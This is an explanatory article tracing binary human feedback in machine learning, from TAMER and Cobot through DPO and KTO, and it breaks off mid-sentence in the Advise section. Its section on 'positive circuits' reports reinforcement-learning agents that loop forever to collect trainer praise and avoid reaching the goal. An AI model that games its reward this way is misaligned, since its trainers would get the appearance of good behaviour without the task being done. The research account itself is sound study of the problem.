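# Good-or-bad feedback as a training signal, from TAMER to Kahneman-Tversky optimization

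## Good-or-bad labels and pairwise comparisons

In good-or-bad feedback, a person marks one piece of a machine-learning system's behaviour as good or bad, and the system is trained on these marks. Researchers first used it on simple agents and game-playing programs, and later on language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The main alternative is pairwise comparison, in which a person sees two pieces of behaviour and picks the better one. The standard methods for training language models on human judgement were developed for comparisons, and good-or-bad marks became widely discussed again for these models only in 2024.

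Suppose someone asks a chatbot how to keep a sliced apple from turning brown, and the model could give either of two answers:

- Answer A: "Brush the cut sides with lemon juice, then keep the slices in a closed box in the fridge."
- Answer B: "Lemon juice."

A rater who gives good-or-bad labels sees one answer at a time. The rater would mark A good, and would probably mark B good too, since it is correct. The labels would then show that both answers are acceptable, but not that A is better. A rater who sees both answers and picks A records that preference. However, the choice doesn't show whether either answer is useful, because the rater would have picked one even if both were useless. Lambert (2025) points out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that a model can still learn from a comparison between two correct answers or two incorrect ones.

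From here on, a *binary label* is a mark of good or bad on a single response or action. A *pairwise comparison* is a judgement of which of two responses to the same prompt is better. *Unpaired data* are labelled responses that need not include both a good and a bad response to the same prompt.

Pairwise comparisons also take more work to collect than good-or-bad labels. For a comparison, the system has to produce two answers and the person has to read both, while a thumbs-up button can sit under an answer the user was going to read anyway. Jung, Han and colleagues (2024) call collecting comparisons labour-intensive in *Binary Classifier Optimization for Large Language Model Alignment*. In *KTO*, the paper that did most to revive interest in binary labels, Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024) describe them as more abundant, cheaper and faster to gather.

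### From an agent in a game to a language model

The vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program improves by trial and error. A common teaching example is CartPole, a small game in which the player pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright on top of it.

The *state* is the situation at one moment. In CartPole it consists of four numbers: the position and speed of the cart, and the angle and turning speed of the pole. An *action* is a move open to the player, here a push to the left or to the right. The *policy* is the rule that determines how likely each action is in each state, and learning means changing the policy. The *reward* is a number that tells the learner how desirable an action or a state is. In the version that Lambert sets out, the program earns 1 for every step on which the pole stays within 12 degrees of upright and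 the cart stays on its track. The program that plays, the *agent*, looks for the policy $\pi$ with the highest expected total:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t} \gamma^{t}\, r(s_t, a_t)\right]$$

Here $s_t$ and $a_t$ are the state and action at step $t$, $r$ is the reward, and the discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

In CartPole, a programmer wrote the reward. A person, called a *trainer*, can also supply it by watching the agent and pressing one button for good and another for bad. TAMER, an algorithm from 2008 and 2009, works roughly this way. The cart moves several times before the trainer can react, so the agent has to work out which push the trainer was judging, a problem called *credit assignment*.

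A language model fits the same scheme in two ways. It writes in *tokens*, pieces of text about as long as a short word. In the token-by-token view, the state is the prompt plus everything the model has written so far, the action is the next token, and the policy is the model's probability for each token in its vocabulary. In the whole-response view, the state is the prompt and the complete response is the only action. *CPGD* (2025), a paper on making reinforcement learning for language models more stable, gives both definitions. Researchers often call the whole-response version a *contextual bandit*, as *From $r$ to $Q^*$* (2024) does. The name comes from the slot machine, where each pull of the lever is a complete round.

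Both views describe the same model, because the probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. With $x$ for the prompt and $y$ for the response,

$$\log \pi(y \mid x) = \sum_{t} \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}).$$

If the whole response is one action, it receives one reward, which makes the feedback sparse, as *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) notes. A thumbs-down on a long answer with one false sentence counts against the whole answer, including the sound sentences. The credit assignment problem remains, but the method does not try to solve it. Lambert lists other differences from CartPole. For example, the policy starts from a capable pretrained model, whereas a game-playing agent usually starts from random moves. One response also does not determine the next prompt, so there is usually no discounting.

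### Reward models, the KL penalty and DPO

No one can write a formula for a good answer, and a person cannot score every answer a model produces during training. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), researchers therefore train a second network, the *reward model*, to predict human judgements as a number $r(x, y)$. The reward model usually starts as a copy of the language model with one extra layer that outputs the number.

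Comparisons contain no numbers, so some assumption has to connect them with rewards. The usual one is the *Bradley-Terry model*, which dates from 1952. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, write it as

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big).$$

The left side is the probability that a rater prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$, and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. If two answers have equal rewards, the rater picks either with probability one half. If one reward is higher by 1, that answer wins 73% of the time, and if it is higher by 3, 95%. To train the reward model, researchers minimise

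$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

averaged over the data, where $y_w$ is the response that won and $y_l$ the one that lost.

These formulas use only the difference between rewards, so rewards of 2 and 1 predict the same choices as rewards of 102 and 101. More generally, Rafailov and colleagues state that adding any amount that depends only on the prompt changes neither the predicted preferences nor the best policy. A reward model trained on comparisons can therefore rank the two answers about the apple, but its zero is arbitrary, so a positive score doesn't mean that an answer is good. Developers often shift the scores so that they average zero, but this is a convention and adds no information about quality. A binary label, by contrast, classifies a single response as good or bad.

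With a reward model in hand, a reinforcement-learning algorithm, typically proximal policy optimization (PPO), adjusts the language model so that its responses score higher. The reward model is accurate only for the sort of responses it learned from, however, and a policy that moves far from them can collect high scores for poor text. It can also collapse onto a few high-scoring answers. RLHF therefore subtracts a penalty for drifting from the *reference model*, a frozen copy of the language model from which training starts:

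$$\max_{\pi_\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big), \qquad \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big) = \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right]$$

In this formula, $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training, with adjustable parameters $\theta$, and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference model. KL stands for Kullback-Leibler divergence. It is the average, over responses drawn from the trained model, of the logarithm of the ratio between a response's probability under the trained model and its probability under the reference model. The divergence is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities and grows as those probabilities move apart. If the reference model gives answers A and B a probability of 50% each and the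 trained model gives them 90% and 10%, the divergence is about 0.37.

The constant $\beta$ sets the price of drifting. The policy that maximises the objective has an exact form:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\left(\tfrac{1}{\beta}\, r(x,y)\right)$$

$Z(x)$ is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. If A and B are the only possible answers in the apple example, both are equally likely at the start, and A's reward is higher by 1, then the best policy gives A 73% of the time at $\beta = 1$, 88% of the time at $\beta = 0.5$, and almost always at $\beta = 0.1$.

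*Direct preference optimization* (DPO), the method that Rafailov and colleagues proposed, comes from solving this formula for the reward:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The awkward part is $Z(x)$, a sum over every response the model could possibly write, which is expensive even to estimate. But it depends only on the prompt. When the Bradley-Terry model takes the difference between two responses to the same prompt, the two copies of $\beta \log Z(x)$ cancel, and what remains is a loss that uses only the language model and its frozen copy:

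$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)\right]$$

The *implicit reward* of a response is $\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}$. It is positive if training has made the response more likely and negative if less likely. (Some methods leave out the factor $\beta$ or apply it elsewhere.) At the start of training the trained and reference models are identical, so every implicit reward is zero and the loss on every pair is $\log 2$, about 0.69. Each step then raises the winner's probability relative to the loser's, with the largest changes on pairs that the implicit reward ranks in the wrong order. DPO needs no separate reward model and no text generation during training. But the loss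 depends only on the gap between the two implicit rewards, so it can fall while the winner becomes less likely, provided that the loser's probability drops by more. Lambert describes this as common in practice.

The term $\beta \log Z(x)$ cancels only when a method compares two responses to the same prompt. With a single labelled response, there is no second copy of the term to subtract and no other response to compare with. A method that learns from binary labels therefore has to set a *reference point*, the level of implicit reward above which a response counts as a gain and below which it counts as a loss. Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO), which takes its idea of gains and losses from the psychology of decisions about money, is the best-known way of setting one.

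### Three things called "binary"

Papers on this subject use "binary" for three different kinds of data, so readers can easily mistake results about one for results about another.

In the work on KTO and the work of Jung and colleagues, "binary" describes a label on a single response. Each record consists of a prompt, a response and a label. Jung and colleagues treat the task as ordinary classification, with a target of 1 for a thumbs-up and 0 for a thumbs-down.

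A paper about "binary preferences" may contain no good-or-bad labels, because a pairwise comparison also has two possible outcomes. Rafailov and colleagues therefore frame the training of a reward model as binary classification and describe DPO's loss as a binary cross-entropy, the standard loss for yes-or-no predictions. Each record in a pairwise dataset holds a prompt and two responses. The raters may have given more than one bit of detail. Lambert reports that some early projects asked them to place their preference on an eight-point scale, from strongly for one answer to strongly for the other, and then reduced it to a binary signal for training.

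Finally, a computer program can produce the 0 or 1, for example by checking whether a model's final answer to a mathematics problem with a known solution is correct. *Tulu 3* (2024), a report on a family of openly documented language models, introduced the name *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* for training on such checks. The checker replaces the reward model and gives a fixed reward for a correct answer and nothing otherwise. In *ReSyn* (2026), which builds problems and their checkers automatically, the model writes several solutions to each question and the checker scores each solution 1 or 0.

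Like a binary label, a checker's score is one bit on one response, so a learning algorithm could take either. But a checker applies the same test every time, whereas two people can disagree about whether the same answer deserves a thumbs-up, and one person can be stricter on some days than on others. The success of training on checkers' scores is therefore weak evidence that training on human labels will work.

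Researchers can convert one kind of data into the other, but imperfectly. To get binary labels from a comparison, they can assume that the winner is good and the loser is bad. Ethayarajh and colleagues did this in most of their experiments and called the assumption naive. In the apple example, it would label "Lemon juice" bad, though a rater looking at that answer alone would probably have called it good. Binary labels can be turned into a comparison only when the same prompt has both a good and a bad response. Developers build such pairs from correct and incorrect solutions to the same problem.

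Most feedback from ordinary use is unpaired. A user sees one answer and marks it or does not, and nobody arranges for the good and bad marks to fall on the same prompts. Jung and colleagues observe that if a chatbot writes well and programs badly, the thumbs-up will gather on requests for writing and the thumbs-down on requests for code, and a learner could mistake a difference between subjects for a difference in quality. Ethayarajh and colleagues designed KTO in the expectation that a larger supply of labels could offset their weaker signal. A developer has to pay for comparisons only when the cheaper, unpaired labels are not enough for the task, raters and amount of data involved.

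## 2001 to 2009: agents trained by button presses, and the TAMER algorithm

Some of the first machines that people trained with praise were robot dogs, and the method came from dog trainers. In *clicker training*, the trainer pairs a click with a treat until the dog gets excited at the sound alone. The trainer can then click each time the dog comes closer to an unusual trick, such as spinning in a circle, and save the treat for the finished trick. *Robotic clicker training* (Kaplan, Oudeyer and colleagues, 2002) adapted this to an enhanced version of AIBO, Sony's four-legged robot. In the version described in a patent on the method, *Training of autonomous robots*, the spoken word "good" replaces the click, and a pat on the head or the word "Bravo" replaces the treat. After "good", the robot tries behaviours close to the one it has just performed. After "Bravo", it stores the behaviour together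 with the command word that the trainer speaks next. *Integrated learning for interactive synthetic characters* (Blumberg, 2002) also drew on animal training, but applied it to animated characters that used reinforcement learning.

### Human feedback as ordinary reward

Cobot was a program that ran as a character in LambdaMOO, a text-only virtual world where people chatted and acted by typing verbs. In *Cobot*, Isbell, Shelton and colleagues gave it nine actions it could take unprompted, such as introducing two users to each other, bringing up sport, starting a word game called a roll call, or staying silent. Any user could type a command to reward or punish it. The program also accepted some of LambdaMOO's playful verbs as weaker signals, such as a hug for praise and a spank for punishment.

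Isbell and colleagues used these signals as the reward for a reinforcement-learning algorithm. Cobot acted only every few minutes, which made credit assignment fairly easy. The algorithm credited feedback to the latest action and, as is standard in reinforcement learning, passed some of it back to earlier actions. Cobot learned a separate policy for each user and mixed the policies of the users present, so that one keen trainer could not set its behaviour for everybody.

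Between May and October 2000, Cobot took 63,123 of these actions, and 254 users gave it 3,171 rewards and punishments, about one for every twenty actions. Of these users, 218 gave 20 or fewer, too few for Cobot to learn any clear preference. One user gave 594 and clearly liked roll calls, and the policy Cobot learned for this user chose them 99% of the time.

The average reward, the usual measure of success in reinforcement learning, went down over the five months. Isbell and colleagues offered two explanations. People got bored with actions they had once enjoyed, and people whose tastes Cobot had already learned no longer bothered to reward it. The second explanation is a problem for any method that treats human feedback as ordinary reward, because the reward then falls when the agent does what its trainer wanted.

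Thomaz and Breazeal (2006), in *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, found a different problem when they had people train a simulated robot in a virtual kitchen. The robot used Q-learning, an algorithm that estimates, for each action in each state, the total discounted reward that will follow. Its reward at each step was the person's feedback plus any reward from the task itself. But people also used the reward button to tell the robot what to do next. Trainers could attach a reward to a particular object, and Knox, Fasel and Stone (2009), in *Design Principles for Creating Human-Shapable Agents*, report that when the robot faced an empty bowl or tray on a shelf, 15 of 18 people rewarded that object although the robot had never touched it. An ordinary Q-learning agent would have credited such a reward to what it had already done. Thomaz and Breazeal changed the robot so that people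 could guide it as well as reward it, and in a second study it learned significantly better on several measures.

### How TAMER works

Cobot and the kitchen robot both added up human feedback over time, as a game-playing program adds up points. Knox and Stone (2008) instead proposed TAMER ("Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement"), which treats each piece of feedback as a label on what the agent has just done.

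A year later, Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, defined the task as the *shaping problem*. "Shaping" is the animal trainers' word for rewarding closer and closer approximations to a behaviour. The agent observes a series of states and chooses an action in each. A human trainer, who knows how its performance will be measured, watches and occasionally sends it a positive or negative number. The agent has to find the best policy it can from these numbers. It receives no reward from the task, even in games that have a score, so the trainer alone decides what counts as good behaviour.

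Knox and Stone argued that giving good-or-bad feedback requires less of people than demonstrating a task or giving advice. To demonstrate a task, a person has to be able to do it. Few people can fly a helicopter, but many more can see when one is flying badly. To give advice, a person has to know exactly what went wrong, and in 2009 most systems that took advice needed it written in a programming or scripting language.

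Let $H(s,a)$ be the feedback that the trainer would give for action $a$ in state $s$. A TAMER agent learns an estimate of this function, $\hat{H}$, from the feedback it has received so far. In the experiments the estimate was a weighted sum of *features*, numbers that describe the state and the action:

$$\hat{H}(s,a) = w \cdot f(s,a)$$

The agent then repeats three steps:

1. It collects the feedback $h$ that has arrived since its last action.
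2. If $h$ is not zero, it compares $h$ with its own prediction for that action and corrects the weights by $w \leftarrow w + \alpha\,\big(h - w \cdot f\big)\, f$, where $\alpha$ is a small constant called the step size.
3. It looks at the new state, predicts the feedback for every action open to it, and takes the action with the highest prediction.

Suppose a Tetris agent starts with all its weights at zero. It drops a piece that leaves two new holes in the stack and makes the tallest column one row higher, and the trainer presses the key for bad, so $h = -1$. The agent predicted 0, so the error is $-1$. With a step size of 0.01, the weight on new holes becomes $-0.02$ and the weight on added height becomes $-0.01$. If the agent must next choose between a placement that leaves one hole and a placement that adds one row of height, it predicts $-0.02$ for the first and $-0.01$ for the second,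 so it takes the second, even though the trainer has never rated either. One key press changes the predictions for every placement that involves holes or height, which is a large part of why the agents learned from so few games.

However, the model needs to include actions as well as states. When Knox and colleagues predicted feedback from the state alone, the agent learned nothing appreciable. Their explanation is that the trainer's feedback would then have to rank all the game's states correctly. If the model includes actions too, the feedback only has to rank the best action in each state highest. The predictions can therefore be far from the trainer's actual feedback and still produce the right behaviour, provided their order is right.

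The agent skips the update when the trainer gives no feedback ($h = 0$). A trainer who presses nothing may be satisfied, distracted or out of the room, so Knox and Stone treated an action without feedback as unlabelled. This avoids part of the problem Isbell and colleagues had. If silence counted as a score of zero, the predicted score for a consistently praised action would fall once the trainer stopped pressing the key. In TAMER, the prediction doesn't change, so the agent can carry on after the trainer leaves.

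**Exploration.** Reinforcement-learning agents usually try some actions at random to find out whether they are better. TAMER agents in these experiments always took the action with the highest predicted feedback from the trainer. When the trainer has punished a bad action often enough, its prediction falls below that of another action and the agent tries that one instead, so the trainer in effect directs the exploration. Knox and Stone acknowledged that this fails when the trainer doesn't know about a good action. This method also requires the agent to score every available action, which is easy for the possible resting places of a Tetris piece but impossible for all the answers a chatbot could write.

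TAMER sets the discount factor $\gamma$ to zero, so only the feedback for the present action matters. It does this because people look ahead when they judge an action. In draughts, a program's natural reward is zero until somebody wins, and the program has to work out which of its many moves were responsible. A human trainer can punish a move that will lose the game twenty turns later, even if it gives up no piece now. Knox and colleagues concluded that the feedback is already a judgement of the action's long-term value, and that this mostly removes the hard part of credit assignment.

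The change to the mathematics is small. Sarsa, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, keeps an estimate $Q(s,a)$ of future reward and corrects it after each step by

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\big[r + \gamma\, Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\big],$$

where $r$ is the reward and $s'$ and $a'$ are the next state and action. Put $h$ in place of $r$ and set $\gamma$ to zero, and what is left is $\alpha\,[h - Q(s,a)]$, the TAMER correction. In an online supplement, Knox and Stone gave readers this recipe for converting a working Sarsa program, together with always taking the best-looking action and making no update when $h = 0$.

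All this assumes that trainers judge the long-term value of an action, and do so consistently. Knox and colleagues presented the first assumption as a conjecture, supported by the good results in Tetris, and researchers later examined more directly what trainers mean by their feedback. Knox and colleagues expected feedback to be less consistent over time, because trainers would become stricter as the agent improved. Somebody teaching a dog to touch a circle on a wall, for example, will at first reward it for going near the wall, and later only for touching the circle. They therefore recommended learning methods that give recent feedback more weight, as TAMER does with its constant step size. Their main evidence that trainers become stricter was the decline in feedback to Cobot. This is weak support, because Isbell and colleagues had attributed the decline to boredom and satisfaction, neither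 of which implies rising standards.

The delay in human reactions and the shifting standards were also why they kept human feedback separate from the task's reward. If the two are added together, as in the virtual kitchen, someone has to decide how many points a key press is worth, and the agent can no longer treat the press as a direct judgement of its action.

### Which action the trainer meant

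In Tetris, the trainer has time to judge each piece while the next one is falling. CartPole moves too fast for that, as does Mountain Car, another standard test problem, in which the agent acted about every 150 milliseconds.

TAMER deals with this by dividing the feedback among recent actions, according to how likely each one is to be the one the trainer meant. It needs an assumption about reaction times, in the form of a probability density $f(x)$ for a delay of $x$ seconds. If an action began $t_i$ seconds before the key press and ended $t_{i-1}$ seconds before it, its credit is

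$$c_i = \int_{t_{i-1}}^{t_i} f(x)\,dx.$$

The credits add up to one. To choose the density, Knox and colleagues looked at a 1984 study by the psychologist William Hockley, who measured how long people took to search a display and press a button. They proposed a gamma distribution, a curve that rises quickly and then tails off slowly, because it resembled Hockley's results. For Mountain Car, Knox and Stone made the simpler assumption that every delay between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds was equally likely.

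The density is then 2.5 per second inside that window and zero outside it. If a key press arrives just as an action ends, the last four actions receive these credits:

| Action, counting back from the key press | Time before the press | Part inside the window | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last | 0 to 0.15 s | none | 0 |
| Second to last | 0.15 to 0.30 s | 0.10 s | 0.25 |
| Third to last | 0.30 to 0.45 s | 0.15 s | 0.375 |
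| Fourth to last | 0.45 to 0.60 s | 0.15 s | 0.375 |

The agent weights each action's features by that action's credit and uses the sum in place of $f$ in the update. Suppose the car has pushed right twice and then left twice when the trainer presses the "good" key. The pushes to the right get 0.75 of the credit, and the pushes to the left get 0.25. Without this correction, the last push to the left would get all the credit, even though the trainer had no time to react to it.

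The method assumes that the trainer had a single action in mind. Knox and Stone accepted that this would sometimes be wrong but expected little harm, since the method spreads credit over neighbouring actions anyway. It also assigns credit only to past actions, so it cannot handle feedback on what the agent is about to do, which Thomaz and Breazeal had found to be common. The written instructions for Mountain Car avoided this problem by telling trainers not to give feedback on an action they expected but had not yet seen, so the experiment does not show how well the method would work with people who were not told this.

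### Tetris

Knox and Stone tested TAMER on Tetris with nine trainers. Five knew artificial intelligence well, and four had no background in computer science. The agent chose where each piece would come to rest, and the trainer pressed P for good or N for bad while the next piece fell. The model used 22 features of the board, including the height of each column and the number of holes. Nobody told the trainers about the features or the learning method. They practised first, and the training itself took about 15 minutes. The person with the best agent won a prize.

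By the third game, the agents cleared 65.89 lines per game on average. Knox and Stone compared this with published results for programs that had learned Tetris without a trainer:

| Method | Best average, lines per game | Games needed |
|---|---|---|
| TAMER | 65.89 | 3 |
| Relational reinforcement learning | 50 | 120 |
| Policy iteration | 3,183 | 1,500 |
| Genetic algorithm | 586,103 | 3,000 |
| Cross-entropy method with reinforcement learning | 348,895 | 5,000 |

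The last two methods are forms of *policy search*, which tries out many policies and keeps the ones that score well, without estimating the value of single actions. They eventually performed thousands of times better than TAMER, but had learned nothing by game 500. Knox and Stone's own attempts with Sarsa reached about 30 lines per game after hundreds of games.

The agents stopped improving early, and most trainers stopped giving feedback by the end of the fifth game because they did not think they could make the agent any better. Most agents therefore played with fixed policies from the sixth game on, and later changes in their scores came from the luck of the pieces. For example, a single game in which an agent cleared 809 lines noticeably raised the average for game nine.

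Knox and Stone suspected that the learning method, rather than the trainers, caused the low ceiling, because other programs that corrected themselves a little after every move had also done badly at Tetris. They also thought that a weighted sum of these features might be able to express an excellent policy but be too simple to predict human feedback accurately. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations from a third, that the trainers could not tell a very good placement from a fairly good one. With nine people, it also provides little evidence about whether expertise helps, and Knox and Stone did not claim otherwise.

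Measuring training by the number of games also favours TAMER, because a simulated game of Tetris takes very little computing time, while TAMER needs 15 minutes of a person's attention. Knox and Stone had other settings in mind, such as robots that wear out and investment programs that lose real money while they learn. In those settings, a method that needs only three attempts is very useful even if its final performance is mediocre.

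### Mountain Car

In Mountain Car, a car starts in a valley with an engine too weak to drive straight up the hill to the goal, so it has to rock back and forth to gather speed. The agent can accelerate left, accelerate right or do nothing, and it loses one point for every step until it reaches the goal.

Nineteen people each trained three agents, and each agent made twenty trips to the goal. Knox and Stone counted each person's first agent as practice and combined the results of the other two. For comparison, they ran two Sarsa agents that used the same kind of features as TAMER. They tuned one for the best total score after three trips and the other for the best total after twenty, adjusting one setting at a time over fifty or more rounds.

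On average, the TAMER agents did better than the first Sarsa agent throughout. They beat the second for the first five trips and then performed about as well as it did. Over all twenty trips, their total was better than that of either Sarsa agent. This is a fairly demanding comparison for TAMER, because the many trial runs used to tune Sarsa are not counted against it. But the trainers who were AI students or postdocs had instructions to drive the car themselves first, until they had a clear idea of the fastest way to the goal, so they knew a good policy before they began training.

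The best five trainers' agents consistently beat both Sarsa agents, while the worst five trainers' agents did somewhat worse than the Sarsa agent tuned for 20 trips. Knox and Stone chose these groups by their results, so part of the gap between them is probably luck. The four trainers without a computer science background did as well as the other fifteen or slightly better.

Knox and Stone concluded that human training gets an agent to a good policy sooner, but that a well-tuned autonomous learner does better in the end. Both games support the first claim, but the evidence for the second comes almost entirely from Tetris, because the TAMER agents in Mountain Car matched the best Sarsa agent on average up to the last trip. Knox and Stone planned to combine the two training signals, giving human feedback more weight at first and using the task's own reward for fine-tuning.

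### Two keys and a numerical scale

TAMER's update accepts any number as feedback, so a trainer could in principle send $+2$ for an excellent move and $+0.5$ for a passable one. In practice, the trainers had two keys. In Tetris, they could press a key several times to make the feedback stronger. In Mountain Car, Knox and Stone told them to use single presses, so the signal was very close to a binary label, with silence as a third possibility.

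If each press counts as $+1$ or $-1$ and the trainer presses many times, the prediction for an action settles near the average of its labels. An action that the trainer marks good four times out of five ends up near 0.6. As with the two correct answers about the sliced apple, two actions that the trainer always marks good both end up near 1, even if one is clearly better.

But these agents never got enough feedback to reach that point. With a step size of 0.01 and a single feature equal to 1, one mark of good raises the prediction for an action from 0 to 0.01, and ten marks raise it to about 0.096. After a short training session, the prediction therefore depends on both how often and how consistently the trainer praised the action. A trainer can show which of two acceptable actions is better by praising that one more often.

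Trainers can also change what they count as good. Knox and Stone suggested to the Tetris trainers that, if the agent was not doing something they wanted, they might punish more and praise less until the desired move appeared, then reward it heavily. A trainer who follows this advice will mark a decent placement bad because a better one was available. The label then depends on a comparison with the alternative the trainer has in mind, and the trainer could have marked the same placement good ten minutes earlier.

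## 2010 to 2018: what trainers mean by good, bad and silence

TAMER uses a discount factor $\gamma$ of zero, so the trainer has to approve the agent's route to a goal step by step. Knox, Stone and Breazeal admit in *Teaching Agents with Human Feedback* (2013) that this is micromanagement. With a higher $\gamma$, the agent would plan ahead. The trainer could reward it only for reaching the goal, and the agent could work out the route itself, perhaps finding a better one than the trainer knows.

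### Feedback as reward, and the loops it can create

In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, Knox and Stone (2012) tested how far ahead an agent should look when its reward comes from a person. The discount factor $\gamma$, which controls this, is rarely below 0.9 when a programmer writes the reward. Earlier projects with human trainers had mostly used lower values, such as 0.7 for Cobot and 0.75 for the kitchen robot, but nobody had pointed out the pattern.

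Knox and Stone thought the explanation was how people give feedback. Of 46 people who had trained TAMER agents in Tetris or Mountain Car, 45 gave more positive feedback than negative, and the other gave equal amounts. Even the eight Tetris trainers whose agents could not clear ten lines a game praised more than they punished. In Thomaz and Breazeal's virtual kitchen, 16 of 18 people also gave more positive feedback than negative during the first quarter of the session, when the robot generally performed worst.

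This bias towards praise does little harm in TAMER, which only compares the actions available now. But an agent that adds up future feedback may find a loop of moves that brings more praise than punishment, and repeat it forever. If the task ends at the goal, the agent has a reason to avoid the goal, because reaching it also ends the praise. Knox and Stone called this the *positive circuits* problem.

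Suppose a robot has to walk to a door three steps away, and the task ends there. The trainer gives $+1$ for each of the first two steps towards the door and $+10$ for the last one. A step away from the door gets $-0.5$ on average, because the trainer lets some of them pass. The robot can walk straight to the door, or it can step forward and back for ever, earning $+1$ and $-0.5$ in turn:

| $\gamma$ | Discounted total for walking to the door | Discounted total for pacing for ever |
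|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10.0 | 2.9 |
| 0.99 | 11.8 | 25.4 |
| 1 | 12 | unlimited |

With a discount factor of $\gamma = 0.9$, the robot walks to the door. At 0.99 it paces, and the trainer would have to more than double the final reward to stop it. At 1, no final reward is large enough to stop the pacing. At 0, the robot compares only the immediate rewards, $+1$ and $-0.5$, so it steps forward every time.

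To see whether this happens with real feedback, Knox and Stone took 19 reward models that TAMER had learned from Mountain Car trainers and had a Sarsa agent maximise each of them at 15 values of $\gamma$. At $\gamma = 1$, the agents failed to reach the goal within 400 steps under all 19 models, which was the worst possible score. At 0.99, they did so under 18. Every model predicted more human reward for the agent trained at $\gamma = 1$ than for the one trained at $\gamma = 0$, although the first drove far worse. Knox and Stone watched five of the failing agents, and all five were moving in loops.

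However, these trainers had taught an agent that did not look ahead, and they might have treated a planning agent differently. In a second experiment, 42 people recruited online each trained a robot to cross a grid of 30 squares, with $\gamma$ fixed at one of five values. Success fell steadily as $\gamma$ rose. The difference between 0 and 0.9 was statistically significant but that between 0 and 0.7 was not, and each of these groups had only eight to ten people. After training, 35 of the 42 reward models contained at least one loop with more praise than punishment. Some trainers seem to have adapted, since those who succeeded at high values of $\gamma$ used relatively more punishment, and one trainer at 0.9 reported that only the punishment key worked.

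A designer could try to remove the loops by subtracting a constant from all feedback, so that every extra step lowers the agent's total. Knox and Stone rejected this because they wanted an algorithm that worked without knowing whether the task had a goal to reach. In CartPole, for example, the aim is to keep the pole balanced for as long as possible, and an agent that loses points at every step does best by dropping the pole at once.

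Knox and Stone's later solution, in *Learning Non-Myopically from Human-Generated Reward* (2013) and the longer *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* (2014), was to send the agent straight back to the start when it reached the goal and count the feedback from the next trip as a consequence of finishing the current one. In the door example, walking to the door would then earn 12 points every three steps, or 4 per step before discounting, while pacing earns 0.25.

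Their algorithm, VI-TAMER, learns TAMER's model of the trainer's feedback, $\hat{H}$, and recalculates the value of every state about 40 times for each step the robot takes:

$$V(s) \leftarrow \max_a \Big[\hat{H}(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s,a,s')\,V(s')\Big]$$

$T(s,a,s')$ is the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$, and the designer has to supply it. With this change, Knox and Stone found that agents generally performed well at every $\gamma$ below 1. They described the result at $\gamma = 0.99$ as the first successful case of an agent learning from human reward while giving substantial weight to future reward. They also found some evidence that, at high values of $\gamma$, trainers can teach an agent where the goal is as well as how to get there, which helps if the usual route is later blocked.

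But recalculating every state is practical only in small problems. When the agent mainly updated states near its current position, as many reinforcement-learning algorithms do, the excess praise again reduced its performance. The small-grid result therefore doesn't show that an agent can safely maximise long-run praise in a larger task.

### Labels as evidence about the right action

*Policy Shaping* (2013), by Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues, introduced Advise, an algorithm that treats a person's labels as evidence about whether an action is right, rather than as a reward to maximize. The person marks some of a reinforcement-learning agent's actions right or wrong, and the agent also receives the game's own reward.

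Let $C$ be the trainer's accuracy, the probability that a label is correct, and suppose an action in some state has received $g$ good labels and $b$ bad ones. If the action is right, the probability of these labels is proportional to $C^{g}(1-C)^{b}$. If it is wrong, the probability is proportional to $(1-C)^{g}C^{b}$. When both possibilities were equally likely beforehand, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(\text{right}) = \frac{C^{g}(1-C)^{b}}{C^{g}(1-C)^{b} + (1-C)^{g}C^{b}} = \frac{C^{D}}{C^{D} + (1-C)^{D}},$$

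where $D = g - b$ is the surplus of good labels over bad ones. For a trainer who is right 80% of the time, a surplus of one label gives 0.80, a surplus of two gives 0.94 and a surplus of three gives 0.98. For a trainer who is right only 55% of the time, it takes a surplus of 14 labels to reach 0.94.

Advise considers only the surplus of good labels over bad ones, so it treats an action with ten good labels and eight bad ones as just as likely to be right as an action with two good labels and no bad ones. TAMER's predictions, which approach the average label, would be near 0.11 for the first action and 1 for the second. Advise assumes that every disagreement between labels comes from trainer mistakes, which occur at a known rate. If the trainer were right 80% of the time, a split of ten to eight would be unlikely whether the action was right or wrong, so in practice it would suggest that the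 estimate of $C$ is too high for this action.

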